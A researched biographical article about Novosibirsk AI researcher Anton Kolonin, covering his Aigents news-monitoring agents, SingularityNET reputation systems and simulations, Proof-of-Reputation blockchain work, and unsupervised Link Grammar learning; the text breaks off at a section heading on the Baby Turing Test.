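# Anton Kolonin: career, Aigents, work at SingularityNET and role in the Russian-speaking AGI community

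## Career in Novosibirsk and the founding of Aigents

Anton Germanovich Kolonin is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and software developer in Novosibirsk, the largest city in Siberia. He founded Aigents, a project that builds personal software agents, which monitor websites and social networks for a user and pass on whatever matches the user's interests. He has also taught at Novosibirsk State University and worked as an architect for SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services. Most of his research is about how a community of people and programs can tell which of its members to trust, and how a program can learn a language from plain text and represent what it learns in a form that people can read and correct. He pursues both as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

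AGI is AI that can learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, whereas a narrow system handles a single task such as chess. Russian authors often call these "strong" and "weak" AI. Kolonin co-wrote a working paper on the international and social consequences of AI for the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. The paper, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* (Карелов, Карлюк and colleagues, 2018), points out that the line between the two is not fixed. A chapter by Dmitry Sheftelovich defines strong AI as a system that can do at least what an adult human can, including planning and drawing logical conclusions. Sheftelovich recalls that at the start of 2016 the board game Go seemed to need strong AI. Go became a weak-AI problem that March, when Google DeepMind's program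 AlphaGo won its famous match.

Two other projects associated with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel come up throughout Kolonin's career. One is OpenCog, an open-source AGI software project whose main architect is Goertzel, according to the Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel*. OpenCog's central component is the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a graph, a network of points and links. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two points. The Atomspace holds hypergraphs, in which a link can join several points at once or join other links, so it can store statements about statements. Several learning and reasoning methods, some using explicit symbols and others using neural networks, are meant to work on the same store.

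SingularityNET, which Goertzel heads, according to DL News, is a marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together with no central owner. In *Decentralized AI marketplace SingularityNET, Integrating social intelligence services Aigents*, Kolonin (2018) told a conference audience that a customer would contract with a single AI node, which may subcontract specialized parts of the job to other nodes. For example, a service hired to summarize a foreign news broadcast might buy transcription from a second service and translation from a third. Kolonin presented the Atomspace as a good basis for such nodes, and Aigents as one of the tools through which ordinary users would reach the network.

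### From software research to SingularityNET

Kolonin holds the degree of candidate of technical sciences, a Russian research degree usually translated into English as PhD. *Kolonin Anton Germanovich*, his entry in the Steklov Mathematical Institute's Math-Net.Ru database, lists the degree and an affiliation with Novosibirsk State University, as does the author note in the 2018 working paper. Neither source gives the dissertation's subject, the year of the award or the awarding institution.

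By 2006 Kolonin was presenting software research in Novosibirsk. *Intelligent agent for web watching*, a paper of his which its journal received in April 2015, builds on two of his earlier works. A conference paper of June 2006 on an "object-relational language" supplied the agent's basic scheme for describing things and their properties. A work from October 2013 on automatically sorting inventory catalogues supplied the "frame", a set of text patterns that must appear in a given order, which the agent uses to find news on a web page. Aigents thus grew out of fairly practical work on data and text matching, though it is described in AGI terms.

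The name Aigents was in use by 2014. *Aigents* (Kolonin, 2015) cites a version of the web-watching paper with that date and the imprint "Aigents Group". The journal version lists Kolonin as a member of the same group, with an address in Novosibirsk. In the 2015 paper, Kolonin reported on an implementation as well as a design, listing basic features and a plan for the remaining ones.

The university connection shows up in November 2017 at the latest. Pavlovskiy (2017), in *Research topics 2017*, a page on the university's AI site, put four student research topics under Kolonin's name:

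- a mathematical study and simulation of Proof-of-Reputation, a way to govern a blockchain by earned reputation
- finding opinion leaders and social structure in online communication
- extracting emotional context from the same kind of data
- learning the patterns and grammar of a language without labelled examples

The contact address belonged to Aigents. The four topics cover most of what Kolonin worked on over the next several years, and the first and last were already in the SingularityNET slides a few months later.

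Those slides, dated 1 March 2018, list Kolonin as both "AI and blockchain architect at SingularityNET" and founder of Aigents. The working paper of the same year adds a third post, lecturer at Novosibirsk State University. His joint publications with Goertzel also began in 2018, with papers on reputation in artificial societies and on language learning in OpenCog, and continued until 2022, according to *Anton Kolonin*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. From 2021 he also published a series of papers on automated cryptocurrency trading, mostly with Ali Raheman and others, about programs that quote buying and selling prices, manage a portfolio or try to predict the market from social media. In 2022 and 2023 he published with Evgenii Vityaev, Andrey Kurpatov and others on a design for decision-making modelled on principles of the brain.

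It is less clear how long Kolonin held the SingularityNET post. The slides for two later talks, *От узкого и слабого к сильному и общему* ("From narrow and weak to strong and general"; Kolonin, 2020) and *Обоснование нейросимвольной архитектуры общего искусственного интеллекта на примере обучения с подкреплением* (on a neuro-symbolic architecture for AGI; Kolonin, 2021), have SingularityNET's web address beside an Aigents copyright line, but this is weaker evidence than a job title. *Приглашаем на воркшоп в рамках конференции AGI-2024* (Kolonin, 2024), an invitation dated 11 August 2024 to a workshop at that year's AGI conference, lists the host as "Anton Kolonin, Aigents/SingularityNET". An undated article by Kolonin for the Russian International Affairs Council has the byline "Founder, Aigents, Architect, SingularityNET". The article discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational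 Awareness*, published in June 2024, so the byline dates from that month or later.

Kolonin has continued his academic work since then. The latest publication Novosibirsk State University lists for him is a journal article dated 5 March 2026, on a model of behaviour based on social evidence and limited resources. The list suggests that he still has a research affiliation with the university, but it does not give his job title.

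### How an Aigents agent works

The 2015 web-watching paper is the clearest account of the original idea. A user gives the agent a list of websites, a list of topics and, where needed, text patterns for recognising a topic on a page. The agent regularly downloads the pages, checks them against the patterns, extracts the values it was set to find and sends the user an update by chat or email, with the time, the site and the surrounding text.

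A pattern can be a string of characters, a group of words treated as equivalent ("large", "huge", "big"), a frame of several patterns in order, or a placeholder filled with text from the page. In Kolonin's running example of storm warnings, the user's pattern matches "storm" or "storms", then some form of "approach" or "move", then the name of a region from a fixed list. A page containing "storm approaching Southwest Siberia" fits the pattern, and the agent can report the region as a separate fact rather than only as a passage of text.

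The agent learns from the user's feedback. The user can accept an item, reject it, or accept it as relevant but not new (Kolonin's example is "good, but don't show it again"). The agent should use these reactions to work out extensions of the user's pattern, and an extended pattern that finds more relevant and more novel news should eventually replace the original. The user can also reward or punish the agent in general by telling it that they feel good or bad. The agent keeps each user's sites, topics and corrections in a separate part of its store, which Kolonin calls its beliefs, so that one user's changes do not affect what another sees.

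Users and agents communicate in the Agent Language, a small artificial language that Kolonin designed for the purpose. Kolonin chose this over ordinary human speech, which in Kolonin's view in 2015 would require much more research and more computing power than consumer devices had. (Large language models have since removed much of that obstacle, but they are opaque, a problem Kolonin's later work on readable models tries to avoid.) The Agent Language keeps English words, drops most of the grammar and has four kinds of statement. "Your feeling?" is an open question. "Your feeling good?" asks for confirmation of a guess. "Your feeling good." is a declaration, which the listener may use as it likes. "Your feeling good!" is a direction, which the listener has to take into its own beliefs. Kolonin conceded that the language might seem weird to native English speakers but expected Russian and Portuguese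 speakers to find it easier, since tone alone can turn a statement into a question in their languages.

The paper also has a long sample conversation in which a user registers, sets up weather sites, defines a storm and corrects a false report. Kolonin presents this as a test of the language, but it was written to show what the grammar allows. The conclusion leaves "real implementation and testing" to later work, and the paper has no figures on how often an agent's finds were right or how fast its patterns improved.

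Around 2017, Aigents shifted its emphasis from websites to people. In a post from about that year, it described an application for "personal social awareness and news mining" that would infer a user's preferences from their behaviour and social network history, without explicit instructions. A year later, Kolonin called the service a "magic mirror" in his slides. By then it drew on news sites, Facebook, Google+, the Russian network VKontakte, the blockchain-based social networks Steemit and Golos, and the Ethereum blockchain.

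The software uses these to build a graph that links the user, the user's friends, their posts, and the words and topics in the posts. Likes, votes and comments link people to posts. The user gets reports on their own interests, their friends' interests, people similar to them, the words and posts that matter most, and their social type, which may be follower, opinion leader, peer or connector. The software was meant to help users "to understand themselves better" as well as to find news.

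### Measuring who is close to whom

Several of the reports rank the people around the user, and the slides have the formulas. Let L_ij be the number of likes that user i gives to person j, and C_ij the number of comments. L_ji and C_ji count the traffic in the other direction. The "best friends" score of j for user i is then

B_ij = L_ij (L_ji + C_ji) / max_j [L_ij (L_ji + C_ji)]

The numerator is the product of what i gives and what i gets back. The denominator is the largest such product among all of i's contacts, so the scores range from 0 to 1.

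If i gives j 4 likes and gets 3 likes and 2 comments back, the product is 4 × 5 = 20. If i gives another person, k, 10 likes and gets one back, the product is 10 × 1 = 10. So j scores 1 and k scores 0.5, although i has liked k's posts more than twice as often. This is because multiplication favours balanced exchanges. Ten reactions split evenly between two people give a product of 25, while the same ten split nine to one give 9. If one side never responds, the score is zero.

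Two other formulas identify one-sided relationships. For "fans", the software divides the likes and comments that i receives from a person by one plus the number i gives that person. For "authorities", it divides the likes and comments that i gives a person by one plus the number i receives from them. Adding one prevents division by zero. Both scores are again expressed as shares of the highest value. A third acquaintance, m, who has given i 6 likes and received nothing back, illustrates the difference, assuming i has written no comments to anyone.

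| Person | i gives | i receives | Best friend | Fan | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j | 4 likes | 3 likes, 2 comments | 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| k | 10 likes | 1 like | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| m | nothing | 6 likes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These measures are simple enough for a user to check by hand, which is a merit in a tool meant to tell people about themselves. However, someone always scores 1, however weak the friendship, so the scores of two different users are not comparable. The best-friends formula ignores comments that i writes, so a person with whom i argues daily but whose posts i never likes scores zero. A comment to i counts in a friend's favour whether it is warm or abusive. The slides also include a "karma" score for each calendar period. If the directions are as above, it adds up the likes and comments that the user gives, not those the user receives, so it is closer to a record of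 activity than to what most people would call karma.

### Release and use

Aigents reached the public as working software. In an undated post on a "smart society", Aigents listed a regularly updated web prototype and prototypes for Android and desktop computers. The post includes Google+ among the working data sources, which dates it to before that network closed in 2019. Users could already get personal profiles, suggestions of useful contacts and news searches, though improvements were still to come. Aigents planned more ambitious functions in stages. Within half a year, it would map a whole community's groups and informal hierarchy. Within a year, it would detect the sentiment of messages, to deal with abusive comments, and warn about fraud and political manipulation. Within two to three years, it would forecast how relationships would develop.

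All those dates depended on money from a partner or a paying customer, and the post was partly an advertisement for one. Aigents was looking for a company to run a pilot, either with software on the company's own servers or through a subscription. Analysing a company's internal messages raises worries about spying on staff. According to the post, employees would sign an agreement to share their business communications, and the service would follow data protection law. The agreement would provide formal consent, but an employee who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

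In about 2019, Aigents announced bots for Telegram, Slack and Facebook Messenger, which sent users their news on any of the three or by email. Users could also add the Telegram or Slack bot to a group chat, which it monitored the same way it monitored websites, and it sent them a private alert when something relevant came up. The core code was open source, the service was free "for now", and anyone who distrusted the central server could set up their own. Commands such as "my email notification true" show that the product still used at least part of the Agent Language of 2015.

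Neither post includes a user count, a named customer or the outcome of a pilot. The public code is good evidence that the software exists and that outsiders could inspect it, but it is no evidence of how many people relied on it.

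## Reputation systems and the use of social evidence

The scores in an Aigents report describe people the user already knows. Scoring strangers in an open marketplace is harder. On SingularityNET, a buyer may have no way to check a seller of AI services in advance, and ratings from earlier buyers help only if they are honest. On an anonymous network, a dishonest seller can open a hundred accounts at little cost, "buy" its own service through them and give itself a hundred top ratings.

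Kolonin's approach gives a rating more weight when the rater has a good reputation. It extends PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, in which links from important pages count for more. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues set out the full model in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (2018), and later papers call it "weighted liquid rank" or Liquid Rank. They also tied the model to AGI, arguing that if general intelligence can emerge from a network of interacting AI agents, that network needs a reliable way to decide which agents deserve credit.

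### How the score works

In his slides of March 2018, Kolonin reduced the method to one formula:

R_i = Σ_t Σ_j R_j · V_ijt

R_i is the reputation of participant i, R_j is the reputation of participant j, and V_ijt is the value of the rating that j gives i in period t. The sums run over all raters and all periods. Since R_j comes from the same formula, the definition is circular. The software avoids this circularity by calculating reputations one period at a time, using the raters' scores from the end of the previous period.

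Suppose three sellers receive only perfect ratings of 1 in a single period. Seller A has one rating, from an established buyer with a reputation of 0.9, and so gets 0.9. Seller B has ratings from five new accounts with reputations of 0.1 each, which add up to 0.5. Seller C has ratings from ten such accounts and gets 1.0, beating A. If newcomers started at 0.5, two fake accounts would be enough to beat A. A low starting score means that a cheater needs more fake accounts, but it also gives honest newcomers very little influence.

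Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, turned the formula into a working procedure. At the end of each period, the software:

1. collects the ratings, which run from 0 (complete dissatisfaction) to 1
2. multiplies each rating by the rater's previous score and, optionally, by the amount paid
3. adds up the results for each seller
4. rescales the sums so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1
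5. blends each result with the seller's old score and rescales again

The new score is C × old score + (1 − C) × latest result, where C is the "conservatism" of the system. At C = 0.9, one good or bad period has little effect on the score. If a seller gets no ratings in a period, their score moves towards a preset "decayed" score, usually 0 in the tests. Newcomers start with a default score.

In the example, step 4 gives seller A 0.8, seller B 0 and seller C 1. If all three started at 0.1 and the blending parameter C is 0.5, their new scores are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.55. Seller B ends up near the bottom of the scale despite having only perfect ratings, because the rescaling compares sellers with each other rather than with a fixed standard.

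Weighting by payment changes the result much more. If A's buyer paid 100 and each fake account paid 1, A's sum is 90 and C's is 1. Seller C has to move real money to match A's sum, although most of it comes back because C owns the accounts that pay.

As another protection, the 2018 model divided each seller's sum by the total weight of that seller's raters, giving a weighted average. A and C would then both get 1, and C's extra accounts would help only by outvoting honest complaints. The 2019 version dropped the division, so volume alone counts in a seller's favour.

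### Simulated markets

In the 2019 paper, Kolonin and colleagues tested the procedure on up to 1,000 simulated agents trading for six months, one in five of them dishonest. In the main set-up, 90% of agents bought and 10% sold, a ratio taken from data on 16 real marketplaces. Dishonest buyers gave perfect ratings to dishonest sellers. These buyers traded ten times as often as honest agents but paid a tenth, a twentieth or a hundredth as much per purchase. Honest buyers rated dishonest sellers 0 and never bought from them again. When honest buyers used the reputation system, they chose at random among sellers with a score of at least 0.4.

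The main measure was "loss to scam", the share of honest buyers' spending that went to cheats:

| Average honest purchase compared with a fake one | No reputation system | Ratings alone | Ratings weighted by payment | Payments alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 100 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

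Ordinary ratings were useless here because the cheats rated each other so often that they came out on top, making the computed scores almost the exact reverse of the true ones. Weighting ratings by payment helped most where fake purchases were very cheap compared with real ones. In that market, "profit from scam", the amount cheats took from honest buyers as a share of what the cheats spent on fake purchases, fell from 44% to 4%.

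These gains are large in relative terms, but they start from a small base. Without a reputation system, honest buyers lost only 1.1% of their spending, probably because each remembered every cheat they had met. Kolonin and colleagues also warned that in a very unhealthy market, where fake trade is comparable in volume to real trade, buyers may be safer relying on their own experience.

The results depended a good deal on the settings. Kolonin and colleagues had found in 2018 that a few very large payments distorted the scores on Ethereum, so they used logarithms to shrink the differences. In the simulated market, taking logarithms of payments made the system fail, presumably because this shrank the gap between real and fake purchases, which was the main protection.

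The best starting score for newcomers remained unclear. With conservatism at 0.5, starting scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave losses of 0.4%, 0.7% and 0.6% in the table's middle market. The paper's text recommends a start of 0.9 with conservatism at 0.1, but the caption to its results highlights a start of 0.1 with conservatism at 0.5. Both combinations had losses of 0.4%, and the second distinguished honest agents from cheats somewhat better.

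There was also a trade-off between protecting buyers ("security") and recognising good sellers ("equity"). *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019) describes equity as a correct assessment of participants' real qualities. When the reputations of inactive agents drifted towards 0.5 instead of 0, accuracy for honest agents rose from 0.78 to 0.92, but accuracy for cheats fell from 0.84 to 0.68 and losses increased. Some victims are unavoidable, since someone has to buy from a cheat before anyone can warn the others.

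A later simulation, in *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022), gave the cheats a better strategy. They paid as much and traded as often as honest agents, so payment alone no longer identified them. They also dropped all their accounts at regular intervals and came back under new names. Only 5% of buyers and 5% of sellers were dishonest. The paper added two defences: one gave more weight to buyers who had been on the market longer, and the other to buyers who had spent more there in total. The table shows loss to scam with 1,000 participants over half a year.

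| Cheats change identity every | No system | Ordinary ratings | Weighted liquid rank | Plus time on market | Plus total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 92 days | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 30 days | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 days | 4.4% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Ordinary ratings made things worse in every case. The time-based defence almost eliminated losses to cheats who changed names every ten days, since their accounts never lasted long enough to build a history. It was much weaker against those who kept their names for half a year. A cheat could probably exploit this by opening accounts early and leaving them to age, but the simulation did not include this strategy.

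A simulation can show that a defence works against a given strategy and can expose a bad defence with little effort, as it did with ordinary ratings, but it cannot show what real cheats would do after reading the rules, which are public in this system. The results also depend on assumptions about how many cheats there are and how much they pay.

There is less evidence from real communities. Part of the 2018 design ran in the public Aigents service, and the code for the marketplace version is open source, but all the published loss figures come from simulations. For Steemit, Kolonin and colleagues compared computed reputation scores with blacklists of suspect accounts and lists of well-known ones. They plotted five accounts of each kind over three months, and the suspect accounts lost their reputation faster. This result is encouraging, but ten accounts are too few to estimate an error rate.

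### Reputation as a way to govern

Kolonin wanted reputation to determine who controls a network, as well as which sellers get business. The computers that maintain a blockchain need a rule for agreeing on what goes into the ledger. Bitcoin's rule, Proof-of-Work, gives more influence to participants with more computing power, while Proof-of-Stake gives more to those with more money. *Reputation System for Online Communities* (2018), a paper in Russian by Kolonin and others, likens Proof-of-Stake to capitalist societies in which the rich always get richer. Proof-of-Reputation would give influence to participants whom others have rated well.

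Kolonin calls this a form of liquid democracy. The term usually means that voters can either vote themselves or hand their vote to a delegate, who can pass it on in turn. In Kolonin's version nobody has to appoint a delegate, because influence flows through everyday ratings. Kolonin and colleagues gave four principles for such a system:

- a rating counts according to the rater's own reputation
- recent ratings count for more than old ones
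- all ratings and scores are public, so that anyone can audit them
- ratings by humans take "unconditional precedence" over ratings by AI systems

The fourth principle addresses the worry that a hostile AI system, or a few people controlling one, could take over a community that makes decisions too fast for humans to follow. It is also the least developed principle. The simulation did not separate human raters from AI raters, and a real network with anonymous members would first need a way to tell them apart.

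Aluko and Kolonin built a blockchain prototype, which they describe in *Proof-of-Reputation* (2021). In each round, the participants with the highest reputation scores form a group that holds more than half of all reputation. The software picks a leader from the group at random. The leader assembles a block of transactions and calculates everyone's new scores, and the other members check both. The block passes if members holding more than two-thirds of the group's reputation approve it. A second chain stores the scores, so no central server has to keep them.

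With 1,000 participants, the prototype processed up to 1,100 transactions a second, against 7 for Proof-of-Work and 60 for Proof-of-Stake in the paper's comparison. It ran on rented Amazon hardware with an artificial network delay, so its speed is hard to compare with that of public networks. Participants took about two seconds to agree on a block of about 100 transactions, which would be only about 50 transactions a second if blocks came one after another. The higher figure must depend on larger blocks or a different way of counting.

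A coalition with only about a third of the network's reputation could approve its own blocks if all of that reputation were inside the approving group, because the group holds just over half of all reputation and approval takes two-thirds of the group's share. Aluko and Kolonin argue that such an attack gets harder as the network grows. They concede that the system is most vulnerable at the start, when everyone has the same score and honest participants can't be told apart from attackers.

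A bigger problem may arise after the start. Participants with good early scores get more attention and business, which bring them more ratings, so the scores become self-fulfilling. Kolonin, Duong and colleagues raise this objection themselves in *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (2022), using Google as an example. Once people find pages mainly through Google, they link to the pages it already ranks first, and better pages further down may never be noticed.

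They propose that buyers choose sellers in proportion to their scores instead of always picking the top one. A seller with 0.9 would get three times as many new customers as one with 0.3, and the second seller would still get enough to show its quality. The marketplace could encourage this with discounts. In a simulation where 90% of agents both bought and sold, average satisfaction was 0.89 under this rule and 0.76 when buyers always took the highest score. Inequity was 0.26 under this rule and 0.43 otherwise, where lower values mean that trade more closely matches the quality of what people offer.

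This is a good reply for markets, and slightly surprising, because spreading purchases around made buyers better off on average. But the simulated buyers followed the rule automatically. Real buyers would need a reason to try the lower-ranked seller, and someone would have to pay for the discounts. The reply also doesn't apply to the blockchain prototype, where a participant outside the top group has no vote in that round. Decay helps there, because members have to keep earning good ratings. Giving extra weight to long membership is the best defence against changing identities, but it would probably make entrenchment worse.

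In *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation*, Znidar and Kolonin (2026) offer newcomers some help by combining the score earned inside a system with scores from elsewhere, such as a completed identity check. In their example, the internal score has a weight of 0.8 and the outside score 0.2. When the outside score rises from 0.5 to 1, the combined score of a participant with no activity rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A newcomer can therefore start with some reputation, provided that the outside source is harder to fool than the marketplace. The paper has only this small synthetic example, and Znidar and Kolonin want simulations of the method's stability and resistance to manipulation before it is deployed.

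### Twitter and cryptocurrency markets

Two studies from Novosibirsk State University applied the method to Twitter, treating each mention of an account as a positive rating. Saxena and Kolonin (2022), in *Application of Liquid Rank Reputation System for Content Recommendation*, took 37,615 posts from 39 cryptocurrency channels and ranked the accounts they mentioned, once by the number of mentions and once by Liquid Rank. They graded the top 50 accounts in each list by hand for influence in the cryptocurrency world, and judged 96% relevant in the Liquid Rank list, compared with 48% in the list based on mentions.

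The difference comes partly from repeated mentions by a single source. The most-mentioned account, which owed much of its total to the Binance channel, did not make the Liquid Rank top 50, as one would want from a defence against a single heavy promoter. However, the paper describes no independent or blind graders, and accounts earned higher grades for things like followings and retweets, so it is better evidence that Liquid Rank finds influential accounts than that it finds good content.

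The second study, Saxena and Kolonin (2024), *Application of Liquid Rank Reputation System for Twitter Trend Analysis on Bitcoin*, tested whether reputation helps to predict Bitcoin's price. It covered 397,117 posts from June 2021 to December 2022 and 21 measures of each post, including its sentiment and signs of distorted thinking such as catastrophizing. Weighting single measures by reputation improved their correlation with the next day's price change by at most about 10%. A combined indicator had a much stronger correlation, about 0.5.

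The 0.5 figure calls for caution because Saxena and Kolonin built the indicator by adding up measures to maximise its correlation with the price, and they describe no separate period on which they tested it. With so many channels and measures to choose from, some combination will fit past prices well by chance. Reputation weighting raised the combined scores by more than half, but on the same data.

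The Bitcoin study overlaps with Kolonin's papers on automated trading. dblp lists "Architecture of Automated Crypto-Finance Agent" in 2021, with Goertzel among the co-authors, followed by papers on market-making agents in 2021 and 2022 and on a portfolio management agent in 2023. A market maker earns the difference between its buying and selling prices and can lose heavily when the market moves fast, so the 2022 agent, designed for volatile markets, combines several strategies and adapts. Kolonin and his co-authors presented these agents at the annual AGI conferences, where trading could serve as a practical test of an agent that has to learn in a changing environment.

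### Beliefs that rest on other people's support

Kolonin also applied the idea behind reputation to how an individual mind forms beliefs. People can't check most of what they hear, so they believe things partly because others they trust believe them. The psychologist Robert Cialdini called this "social proof". Kolonin uses the term "social evidence" to mean that an agent believes a piece of information to the degree that trusted others support it. If a close friend and a stranger disagree about whether a road is closed, the agent would lean towards the friend, and more so if other friends agreed with that friend.

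Kolonin used this idea in a 2016 paper on collective intelligence with Evgenii Vityaev and Yuriy Orlov. A 2018 paper he wrote alone added limited resources to the model and linked it to "empathy-driven" AI. In this model, an agent doesn't have the time or energy to weigh every claim against everything it knows, so trust also saves effort.

Kolonin (2026), in *Cognitive architecture and behavioral model based on social evidence and resource constraints*, brings the two principles together in a fuller design, published in the journal *Brain Informatics*. It divides an agent's knowledge into four overlapping graphs:

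- the Foundation Graph holds core values, automatic skills and beliefs that the agent doesn't question, which makes them cheap to maintain
- the Social Graph holds the people and sources the agent knows and how far it trusts them
- the Evidence Graph takes in incoming facts, predictions and actions, reliable or not
- the Imagination Graph holds the agent's current, uncertain picture of the world and of what it might do next

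An inference engine builds the last graph from the other three. It weighs each incoming report by who supports it and how it fits with the agent's foundations. The agent similarly judges its own possible actions by how the people it trusts have reacted or would be likely to react. This requires a rough model of what those people believe, including what they think of each other.

Resource limits affect both the agent's memory and its inference. The agent keeps what it is working on in short-term memory, moves important knowledge to long-term storage and forgets what it doesn't need. It can also prune its model of the world. In one example, it drops rare continuations of the word "how", which leaves three options to store and consider instead of five. The engine is supposed to find the best answer it can within the time and energy available, even if a longer search would find a better one.

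Kolonin argues that such agents could be trustworthy because people could inspect their beliefs and align them with human values. The abstract lists decision support, psychological treatment, online security and community management as possible uses, but these are expectations, and it gives no experimental results. One problem with the principle is that an agent that takes its beliefs from people it trusts will also adopt their mistakes, and if a false belief becomes part of the Foundation Graph, the agent no longer questions it. Reading the graph would help people find the error only if they don't share the false belief.

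## Language learning and interpretable AI

Kolonin wanted people to be able to inspect both an agent's beliefs and its grasp of language. In 2017 he began leading SingularityNET's work on unsupervised language learning, according to his speaker biography on Underline, a site for conference recordings. The project aimed to build a program that would read raw text, without a dictionary or examples labelled by linguists, and write out the grammar as rules that people can read and correct.

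Vepstas and Goertzel (2014) proposed the plan in *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus*. They wanted an alternative to training on hand-annotated texts, and they expected learning syntax and learning meaning to guide each other. Another reason for the plan was practical, since tools that depend on human labour exist only for the most popular languages, as Glushchenko, Suarez, Kolonin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning*.

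Linas Vepstas, an OpenCog researcher, had begun one version of the software inside the Atomspace. Kolonin's team built a second version in Python that kept its data in text files, and presented it at the AGI conferences of 2018 and 2019.

### From raw text to a grammar

Both versions produce a Link Grammar, a description of syntax that specifies, for each word, the kinds of links it can form with words to its left and right. A verb such as "sees" needs a subject on its left and an object on its right, written as the connectors S- and O+. A noun that can serve as a subject has the matching connector S+. A sentence is grammatical if all of its words' connectors can be matched.

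Vepstas (2019), in *June 2019 Mini Dictionaries*, breaks the learning process into five steps. The software:

1. makes a provisional parse of each sentence by drawing links between its words
2. cuts the parse up and records, for each word, the set of links it had in that sentence
3. counts how often each word occurs with each set of links
4. groups words with similar counts into grammatical classes
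5. writes the classes and their links into a dictionary

The ordinary Link Grammar parser can then use the dictionary to parse new sentences. The researchers scored the resulting links by comparing them with those from the Link Grammar project's own English dictionary, which linguists wrote by hand.

The first step relies on mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

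MI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

If word a is the left-hand word in 5% of all pairs and word b is the right-hand word in 4%, they would pair by chance 0.2% of the time. If they actually make up 1.6% of pairs, the ratio is 8 and the mutual information is 3. The parser then picks the tree that joins all the words of the sentence, without loops, and has the highest total mutual information.

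The sentences "the cat sleeps", "the dog sleeps" and "the dog barks" are enough to show the grouping. Suppose the parser links each word to its neighbour.

| Word | "the" on the left, "sleeps" on the right | "the" on the left, "barks" on the right |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |

Vepstas's version treats each row as a vector and compares the vectors' directions. The cosine similarity of "cat" and "dog" is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Vepstas tried several cutoffs for joining a class, and the two words would join at 0.65 but not at 0.75. If they join, "sleeps" and "barks" both follow a member of the same class, so they can form their own class. The dictionary then accepts "the cat barks", which was not in the text. A grammar needs to generalize in this way, but the example also shows how a loose cutoff can lead to mistakes.

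A stricter algorithm that Kolonin's team used merged only words with exactly the same combinations of links, so it would keep "cat" and "dog" apart here. Kolonin acknowledged that this algorithm overfitted, or stuck too closely to its training text, and he wanted grammars with hundreds of rules instead of thousands.

### How well the learned grammars parsed

Kolonin reported an apparently perfect result in April 2019, in the mailing-list thread *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora* (Vepstas, Kolonin, Goertzel and others, 2019). The text was a collection of children's books from Project Gutenberg, without the direct speech. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's links that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference links that the program finds):

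F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Over all sentences, F1 was 0.65. Over sentences in which every word occurred at least five times, it was 1.00.

Vepstas at first wanted the team to publicize the result widely. Then it emerged that the team had replaced the provisional parses with correct ones from the hand-written English dictionary to test the later steps separately, so the input was not raw text. Vepstas now compared the result to a check that the code had no bugs. Goertzel thought it also showed that this way of grouping words works if the parses are good, but called it "not yet the conceptual breakthrough we are chasing". Goertzel's reading seems fair, though the test was easy because the team scored the grammar against the same parses it had used to learn it.

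Two months later, Vepstas tested three of the team's dictionaries on other sentences. One came from correct parses, one from linking each word to its neighbours, and one from trees that used word associations extracted from BERT, a neural language model. The table shows F1 over all sentences.

| Test sentences | Correct parses | Neighbour links | BERT associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 from the "gold" set, similar to the training books | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
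| 2,513 from three children's books | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 1,832 spoken by parents to children | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 579 showing varied English constructions | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 4,236 from a list of past parser problems | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Even with correct parses as input, the grammar did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, mainly because it missed links. On parents' speech, its precision was 0.83 but its recall was only 0.29. Vepstas blamed the training books, which are a poor sample of modern English. His own small dictionaries, built from a larger and broader set of texts, scored about 0.49 on the varied constructions, although they also had a method for guessing unknown words.

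Vepstas and Kolonin disagreed about what the second and third columns meant. Vepstas argued that the quality of the first parse hardly matters, because random errors cancel out over enough text, as noise does in a radio telescope. He expected that a learner given parses with 30% errors could still produce a grammar more than 80% accurate, but admitted he had no proof. Kolonin replied that parses do matter, and that the trees based on word associations were no better than links between neighbouring words. The table supports Kolonin, at least for the amount of text the team had: on the children's books, F1 fell from 0.72 to about 0.5 when the input got worse. Goertzel accepted Vepstas's argument in principle but noted that the real trees had far more than 30% errors.

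By 2022 Kolonin considered the first step the project's weak point. Kolonin and Ramesh (2022), in *Unsupervised Tokenization Learning*, wrote that the earlier work had shown how to learn a grammar from high-quality parses, but could produce only low-quality parses without supervision. Mikhaylovskiy (2022), in *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models*, gives the deeper reason that counts of word pairs ignore context. For example, "saw" and "wood" get a single score, whether the text is about seeing a wood or cutting wood. More text makes that score more precise but does not separate the two uses.

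### The Baby Turing Test

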